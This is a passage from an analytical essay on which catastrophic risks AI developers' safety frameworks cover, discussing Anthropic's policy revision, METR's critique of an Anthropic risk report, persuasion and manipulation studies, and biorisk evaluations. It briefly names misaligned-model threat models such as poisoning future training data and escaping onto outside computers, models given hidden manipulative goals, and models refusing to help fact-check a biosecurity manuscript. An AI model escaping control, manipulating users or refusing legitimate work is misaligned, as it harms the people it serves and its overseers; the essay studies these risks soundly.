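OpenAI applies the rule that Premise 2 describes, but Anthropic does not. Even at OpenAI, the rule better explains why some risks were left out than why biology and cyber were included, because those two also had to meet four other criteria.

### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to written arguments

Anthropic could include misalignment more easily after it changed its policy's requirements. The older versions used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), fixed sets of protections that the company had to have in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It had committed to pausing development and deployment if the protections were not ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, kept capability thresholds but replaced most of the higher levels with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly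 more likely. Anthropic also began publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it argues for its assessment of each risk.

The company explains that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which protections a more capable model will need. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. It would like third parties to judge the arguments eventually, but for now its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The policy requires outside review only if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it.

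Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025, and led the rewriting of its policy. He gave his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post published the same day as the new policy. He now thinks he and METR overestimated how much capability evaluations would reveal about risk. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping novices make chemical or biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

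Karnofsky calls the space between these two findings a "grey zone". The original plan assumed that a model would cross a single line, early enough for companies to prevent harm but with evidence clear enough to persuade governments to act. He instead expects developers to spend a long time in the grey zone. This weakens the idea that weapons risks are easy to measure, because the biological threat had more tests than almost any other and Anthropic still could not say whether the risk was high or low.

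Karnofsky also thought Anthropic could not meet the requirements of the higher levels. The next level would probably have required protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting model use so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should pause alone.

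A threshold with such serious consequences can distort the measurement it depends on. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". Williams and Freund explain that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger a very burdensome response or a pause. More precise tests would not have removed this incentive, because people would still have had to interpret the results.

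Karnofsky does credit the old policy with one partial success involving weapons. Anthropic made its models much harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help) for a few dangerous uses, and he believes this would not have happened without something very much like the policy. Researchers had to build classifiers, engineers had to fit them into products, and other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions. Busy people across the company cooperated because there was a written goal. Yet he feels "pretty uncertain" that the result was worth all the effort and priority it received, and he does not put harm from weapons among the harms with the very highest stakes.

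The same thing may have happened in security. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky considers those limits reasonable, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it more generally. In both cases, a definite commitment attracted effort that a vaguer concern might not have. Karnofsky was in a position to know, though he was also defending a change he had championed.

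### What went wrong when Anthropic argued instead of measured

Written arguments let a company include risks that it cannot test well. They also leave more room for weak evidence, as METR found when it reviewed the part about automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

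By then, most of the company's autonomy tests were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

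METR found several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer.
- The title and opening told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this could encourage answers that understated the model's abilities.
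- Five employees initially gave an answer that implied higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, which could have pushed the results in one direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
- METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work.

Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this a miscount in the summary of its original review, because Anthropic had treated a missing response as a negative one. In the correct count, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR learned this from correspondence with Anthropic, so a reader of the published report could not have found the error.

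A better survey would not have filled two gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example by writing all the code, running the experiments and analyzing the results while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields without arguing that it would be automated first. METR thought this order likely, but wanted evidence comparing the fields.

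METR wrote two versions of its review. The original assessed the report as it stood on April 27, 2026, and the updated version assumed corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. In the updated version, METR dropped the complaint about the missing answer and no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence. Its main verdict stayed the same. METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

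METR reached its conclusion mainly from evidence outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible account of it largely automating a dangerous field of research. In this case, an argument became convincing only when someone added tests and observation. More encouragingly, an outside reviewer with access to private material found the errors and published them, and Anthropic did not use its right to veto publication.

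Good tests are still scarce. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an internal model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic still kept automated research among its core threats. If it had chosen this risk only because it was tractable to assess, the failure of the tests would have been a reason to drop it.

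Arguments can also have a streetlight problem. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or escaping onto outside computers. thezvi finds the list useful but objects to the claim that it is sufficient. Preparing answers to these eight dangers shows little about dangers the company did not think of. This resembles his complaint about OpenAI's criteria, except that the limit here is what people can imagine rather than what they can test.

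### Law, government and imitation

Developers might also concentrate on weapons and cyber because a law requires it. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

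A company can support this definition without building its own framework around it, as Anthropic does. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53 for new legislation, although its own policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic says the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and does not adopt any legal definition.

Law is also a poor explanation for the original choice of risks, because Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, before SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the European Union's AI Act was in force. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three laws, so the companies have at least partly influenced the legislators. The laws may now make the companies' early choices harder to undo.

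European law has pushed toward a wider list of risks. The framework OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties includes manipulation and loss of control, which are not Tracked Categories in its voluntary framework. Under the EU code, companies identify a risk before they define measurable tiers for it, whereas OpenAI asks whether it can measure a risk before deciding to track it.

Government partners are a second possible influence. OpenAI says that its choice of risks draws, where appropriate, on feedback from the US government and its partners, as well as on legal and policy mandates. This does not show how much influence the government has. OpenAI describes the government's role in some detail only for nuclear weapons, which it left off its list of tracked risks partly because of the government's control over classified information. If government concern about weapons mainly determined the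 list, nuclear weapons would probably be on it.

Imitation is a better-supported explanation. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework helped shape its five criteria, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Williams and Freund write that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy. The seven frameworks compared earlier are therefore not independent judgments about which risks are worst. If five companies list cyber because two others did, their agreement adds little evidence that cyber belongs there. Anthropic's removal of cyber from its policy can test this explanation. If other companies now drop cyber too, without new evidence that it has become less dangerous, they are probably copying.

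Imitation can explain how a list of risks spread, but not why the first list included the risks it did. Karnofsky recalls that there was already a lot of interest in testing models for dangerous capabilities when he and METR designed the first policies, and that they hoped to tie those capabilities more closely to threat models. His account gives premise 2 some support, since it places the interest in testing before the policies. But researchers may have wanted to test for those capabilities because they already feared what people could do with them.

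## Harmful manipulation, which one developer dropped and another added

In 2025, two leading developers made opposite decisions about the same kind of risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April, having tracked it since the first version in December 2023, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The case bears on premise 2 because it raises the question of whether measurability can change. Developers have some excuse for leaving manipulation out if it is inherently hard to measure. But if it is hard to measure only because few people have tried, a rule that favors measurable risks favors the ones developers have already chosen to study.

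### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. The category covered the risks of "convincing people to change their beliefs", or to act on them, through content that a model generates. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion had been rare because it took so much human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. The company therefore defined the levels by comparing models with human persuaders:

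- **Low:** The model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** It matches typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- **High:** It matches a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections.
- **Critical:** It can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, so a High rating for persuasion could have blocked a release. The company called its risk levels in all four categories speculative because the study of catastrophic AI risk had barely begun.

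OpenAI later tested its models for persuasion, and it rated o1 Medium in that model's system card. It found o1's written arguments about as persuasive as human-written text on the same topics, but no better than the work of top human writers. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that several recent models had risen to Medium when the company stopped testing for persuasion. OpenAI could therefore measure persuasion well enough to rate its models, but it is less clear how it would have recognized a High model, since comparing essays cannot show that a model could sway a whole country.

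### Which criterion persuasion failed

When OpenAI removed the category, it wrote that its framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which of its five criteria the risks did not meet.

The reference to severe harm points to the severity criterion, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm had hardly changed. The 2023 framework covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals", and it counted persuasion among them. The 2025 version kept the dollar figure and changed "many individuals" to thousands.

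The fifth criterion, that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, fits the rest of OpenAI's explanation better. The company wrote that many of the challenges around persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which implies that remedies exist. Among its own contributions, it cited its work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject.

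OpenAI did not mention measurement. Its persuasion tests may not have met the requirement to track severe harm closely, but that alone would not explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion, since it could have moved the category to the Research Categories, as it did with nuclear weapons.

### Usage rules and the problem of reversibility

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three replacements for the category: the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence campaigns. None of these depends on a capability threshold, so they can apply to a model of any ability, but they also don't require OpenAI to hold a model back once it reaches a certain level of persuasiveness.

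The decision divided outside experts. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

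An anonymous AI safety researcher at another organization thought OpenAI's terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion. He considered malicious persuasion hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Premise 2 attributes this reasoning to developers, but here it came from someone outside OpenAI.

Critics also dispute the idea that society can repair the damage. People have to recognize a harm before they will try to undo it, and those whom a model has persuaded no longer see one. A persuasive enough model could even convince people that it was not dangerously persuasive. This argument is strongest for a model at OpenAI's old Critical level and weaker for one at Medium, because its audience still hears from opponents, journalists and friends.

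### Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind set its threshold at the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional harm at severe scale. OpenAI had compared models with human persuaders, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm a model's influence would lead to. Google DeepMind marked the threshold "exploratory" and called research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent".

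Google DeepMind conceded that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, points that resemble OpenAI's case for removal. It still included the risk, but cited these points as reasons to avoid very costly security for model weights. In the April 2026 version, it recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for CBRN weapons and cyber.

That version's new, lower Tracked Capability Levels cover CBRN weapons and misalignment but not manipulation. A lower level might suit manipulation well, because experiments have found moderate effects but nothing close to a catastrophe.

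A threshold also does not mean that a model will refuse harmful requests today. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked models to persuade users on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, with no attempt to bypass its safeguards. On this measure, OpenAI, which had dropped persuasion from its framework, did better than Google DeepMind, which had added it. However, the test measures willingness to persuade, while Google DeepMind's threshold concerns the ability to persuade.

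### How far models can move people

The largest experiments on whether AI can change political opinions ran from December 2024 to May 2025, so they were under way when OpenAI removed the category. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the model tried to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

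The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with the control group, and GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Most of the change had faded, which counts against the claim that current models persuade people irreversibly, but it is still notable that a conversation of about nine minutes had any effect a month later.

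Larger models tended to be more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Differences in later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o's instructions emphasized information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% when they did not. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed.

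One result supports OpenAI's view that a developer cannot solve the problem alone. The researchers paired a small model that anyone can download with a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly equal to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could use such a model without being subject to a leading developer's safeguards.

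Opinion is only a proxy for what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested behavior in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The control group talked with an AI model about a neutral topic.

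The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organization behind the petition an average of £0.08 more from a small bonus.

Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on how many people signed. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, the one that relied on information about the issue changed attitudes most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points, against 23.7 for a strategy that mixed all the others. The models mostly increased signing among people who already supported the cause. With only 15 combinations and eight strategies, the experiments could have missed a modest correlation. Even so, a developer that tested only for changes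 of opinion might misidentify its most dangerous model.

Neither British study separated honest persuasion from manipulation. Google DeepMind researchers tried to do so with Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. It reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health.

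The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering the participant toward a riskier investment fund. They also told it to use specific manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation in another. The control group read cards that favored one side, which is a harder comparison for the model to beat than no information.

In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they had not. More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. Both versions of the model outperformed the cards on policy, with no significant difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, while disparaging an outside group was associated with larger ones. Counting manipulative tactics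 is much cheaper than running a study with thousands of people, but it would be a poor substitute for one.

The effects also varied by subject and country. The model influenced people most on finance and least on health. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing belief. Each of the three subjects had two tests of behavior, one involving the participant's own bonus money. The conditions differed significantly on only two of these six tests: willingness to sign a petition or take a similar step on policy, and investing the bonus in finance. Results from India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer would need many such studies to describe one model's abilities, and would have to consider repeating them for the next model.

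### From a changed opinion to severe harm

Several more things would have to happen before these results led to a catastrophe. People who aren't being paid must choose to have the conversation. The effect must last long enough to influence what they do, and enough people must be swayed in the same direction to change a major outcome, even though opponents can use the same tools. That outcome must also cause harm on the scale the frameworks address.

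A rough calculation shows how much depends on the first of these steps. Suppose a conversation shifts someone's opinion by 10 points and 40% of the effect, or 4 points, remains after a month. If one voter in a hundred has such a conversation, the electorate's average opinion moves by 0.04 points. Both British studies describe reach as a major limit. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may matter more than choosing the right technique.

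Reach would be less of an obstacle for a company or government that controlled a popular assistant, because people would already be using it. The finance studies come closer to this case, because participants believed they were testing an investment platform and did not know that the model had another goal. No experiment has yet measured the effect of years of such conversations.

The evidence for the early steps is better for persuasion than for biology. Persuasion researchers can observe the behavior that worries them, or a mild form of it, in thousands of ordinary people, while biology testers have to rely on harmless stand-ins. Persuasion also needs no laboratory, materials or specialist skill, and lacking any of these could stop a would-be biological attacker even with a model's help.

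The later steps are much weaker for persuasion. A contagious pathogen spreads without anyone's agreement, so one successful attack could be enough. OpenAI estimates that a new agent in the most dangerous class could cause millions of deaths and that society would have few defenses. A persuasion campaign has to win over many people, and its effect on deaths or economic damage depends on what those people, and the leaders they support, then do. Persuasion may not even be harmful. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, which would also count as persuasion on a test.

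Researchers could fill some of these gaps by following people for longer, studying assistants in everyday use, or testing what happens when two models argue for opposite sides. But they cannot stage a national crisis to see whether a model can cause one, and ethics rules prevent them from doing real harm even on a small scale. Manipulation is therefore hard to measure partly because it has been neglected, which money and effort can correct, and partly because of the nature of the harm.

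### Whether the tests or the threshold came first

OpenAI included persuasion in its framework before it had developed tests for it. The company set levels for persuasion in 2023, which it called speculative, then developed tests and rated several models. It removed the category when it had more evidence than at the start. Being measurable was not enough to keep the risk in the framework, as with cyber at Anthropic.

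Google DeepMind studied manipulation before adding a threshold for it. Akbulut and colleagues built on a classification of manipulative tactics that the company's researchers had published with others in 2024. When Flynn and colleagues announced the threshold, they wrote that it "builds on and operationalizes" the company's earlier research. A representative said the same day that the company had already developed new evaluations, including studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). By November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation as one of the framework's four main domains. The company published the full experiments the following March.

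This order fits a mild version of premise 2, in which a company is more likely to add a risk to its framework once someone there has worked out how to study it. The stronger version, in which developers wait for good measurements, does not fit because Google DeepMind added manipulation when it considered the research to be at an early stage. The threshold also does not say how large a change in belief or behavior counts as "substantial". The company can now measure how often Gemini 3 Pro changes someone's mind about an investment, but it still has to judge how much influence of this kind would make the model dangerous.

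## What chemical and biological evaluations measure

Developers have measured proxies for biological risk more often than for almost any other risk, so biology is a good test of premise 3, the claim that the measurements reveal less about real risk than they appear to.

The evidence forms a chain that runs from exam questions to real attacks.

| Evidence | What testers observe | What they have to assume |
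|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether a model knows hazardous facts | Attackers fail because they lack those facts |
| Troubleshooting tests | Whether a model can explain why an experiment went wrong | A user can describe the problem, recognize a good answer and carry it out |
| Expert red-teaming and written plans | How much help people can get from a model, and how good the resulting plans look | Graders can tell on paper whether a plan would work |
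| Novice laboratory trials | Whether beginners do better at harmless tasks with a model | The tasks, laboratory and volunteers resemble those in a real attempt |
| Real attacks | Who tried, how, and with what result | Attempts come to light, and past ones resemble future ones |

Inferring the risk of an attack from a multiple-choice score relies on most of these assumptions. Turner (2026), who had spent about 15 years in and around biodefense, reviewed hundreds of papers on the subject in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. His review is mostly about the gap between what the tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

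### Exam questions and troubleshooting

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a computer can grade. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg (2025) for the research group Epoch AI, looked at eight developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

The simplest benchmarks test knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its main purpose was to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz. A high score would be alarming if attackers were held back mainly by not knowing facts, but much of this material is in textbooks.

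LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, is closer to practical work. In one part, the model must find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resemble real ones. They also pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

They put more trust in the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot difficult virology work, often from an image. Its designers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching the web. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on such questions.

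Even this test assumes a competent user. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions and use technical terms. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention or how to tell a good answer from a confident wrong one.

### Why a high score settles so little

A model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through making one, so a low score is good evidence of low risk. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because a model may know the answers and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Companies could therefore use the tests to help rule out danger while models scored below human experts.

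They lost that option as the tests became saturated. In early 2023, most models scored below the expert level. By June 2025, Ho and Berg found that models had clearly passed it on most public benchmarks. Of the three benchmarks developers used most, only the Virology Capabilities Test still left room for scores to improve.

Saturation can also hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a possible example. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the older o1. The company had used an easier version of the test, with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires a model to identify every correct choice, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

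*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method that separates the difficulty of each task from the ability of each model. Many tasks had become uninformative, but a group of harder ones still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that should, in theory, be relevant to real-world risk. This is a reason to take the progress seriously, though the link between those tasks and an attack remains theoretical.

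### What outsiders can check

A test result is also hard to interpret if the developer doesn't report how it ran the test. Reed and colleagues compared the public reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They chose three companies that were among the most transparent.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven. None included an example question from a benchmark or a full account of how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model. None stated concretely what evidence would have disproved its conclusions. This last omission matters most for premise 3, because readers cannot tell whether any score would have led the company to a different decision.

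The companies also omitted different information. All three used a form of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind reported a margin of error without human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison was slightly unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder version of the virology test.

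Reed and colleagues examined only benchmarks, so their findings do not cover red-teaming or trials with people. Companies also share some details privately with government institutes and have good reasons to keep some material secret. Ho and Berg accept the need for some secrecy but doubt that it explains every gap in what companies publish. For example, Anthropic set a fivefold improvement as one sign of significant additional risk in a trial of weapons planning. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether any participant could have reached that threshold.

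Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini, but Ho and Berg found no published information about biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Model refusals also make independent review harder. When Turner tried to have AI agents check his manuscript against its sources, nearly every model he used refused at some point because of the subject.

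### Expert testers and written plans

A specialist can test a model more thoroughly than a quiz can, by asking follow-up questions and noticing errors. But the results are harder to apply to beginners, because a specialist may get help that a beginner would not know how to ask for.

Uplift trials measure more directly how much a model helps people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. With groups this small, a few unusually able people could change the result.

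In 2026, Anthropic ran two more trials for its Mythos Preview model, one on virology procedures and one on catastrophic scenarios. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but even their best plans were not fully workable.

A written plan leaves out two obstacles that skeptics consider decisive. People need hands-on skill, which they acquire by practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to acquire without attracting notice. Ho and Berg think both objections have some force, but they reply that virologists do not rank manual skill far above other obstacles and that many people already have access to a laboratory. Tests on paper could not settle the question.

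### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested hands-on skill directly, in the largest and longest trial of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the trial. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned to a group.

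The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

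In the table, the risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so a ratio above 1 means the success rate was higher with models. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
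| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Five people completed the core tasks with only the internet, and four did so with models. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the difference for growing cells came close (P = 0.059).

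The secondary results were more favorable to the models. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). In the full group, people with models succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. The researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, so one significant result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had tested only one task.

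The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, more people succeeded with models than without. A statistical model gave an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that access to AI helped people get further. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

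Based on usage records, how people used the models may partly explain the small effect. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded an image to them. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so limited use alone does not explain the result.

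As the weeks passed, participants who had models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

### The smallest effect the trial could detect

The trial had too few successes to support a firm conclusion about the core tasks, which proved far harder than almost anyone expected. Hong and colleagues had chosen the number of participants to detect a difference of about 22 percentage points, assuming that 18.8% of people would finish with only the internet and 40.4% with models. In a survey, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated 12% and 27%.

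Five of the 76 people with only the internet finished. Under the trial's statistical test, the result would have been significant only if at least 13 of the 77 people with models had finished. That is 17%, or 2.6 times the rate without models.

A well-designed trial should also have a good chance of finding a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly the one at which the gap between the two groups equals 2.485 standard errors. This multiplier combines 1.645, for a one-sided test at the 5% level, with 0.84, for an 80% chance of success. With about 76 people per group and a base rate of 6.6%, the gap is

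(1.645 + 0.84) × √[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 76] ≈ 0.134,

which is the difference between 6.6% and 20%. The models would therefore have had to triple a beginner's chance of finishing. The trial's exact test is a little less sensitive than this formula, so the real figure is slightly higher.

A model that only doubled the chance, to about 13%, would probably have gone unnoticed. Hong and colleagues put the probability of detecting a doubling of the odds at 36%. Whether a doubling would be dangerous depends on how many people try and how close they already are to succeeding, which a laboratory trial cannot show.

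The trial still ruled out some large effects. The interval for the core tasks ends at 2.62, well below the fivefold improvement that Anthropic used as a danger threshold for written plans. The two studies measured different things, but the trial would probably have detected a fivefold improvement in the laboratory. A member of the trial's team wrote in METR's account that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That seems reasonable, since beginners with excellent virology advice still mostly failed.

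### From mid-2025 models to late-2026 models

The trial tested a combination of models, users and tools that no longer exists. Four new leading models came out during it, and developers have released several generations since. A model that makes fewer errors in choosing materials would remove one of the obstacles that Hong and colleagues observed. People have also had more practice using AI.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that increasingly do some biological design work on their own, including work with specialized tools that a beginner could not operate. Experts can use the same agents to test many more designs than before. The 2025 trial measured the effect of advice on people who did every step by hand, so its results may not apply to help from these agents.

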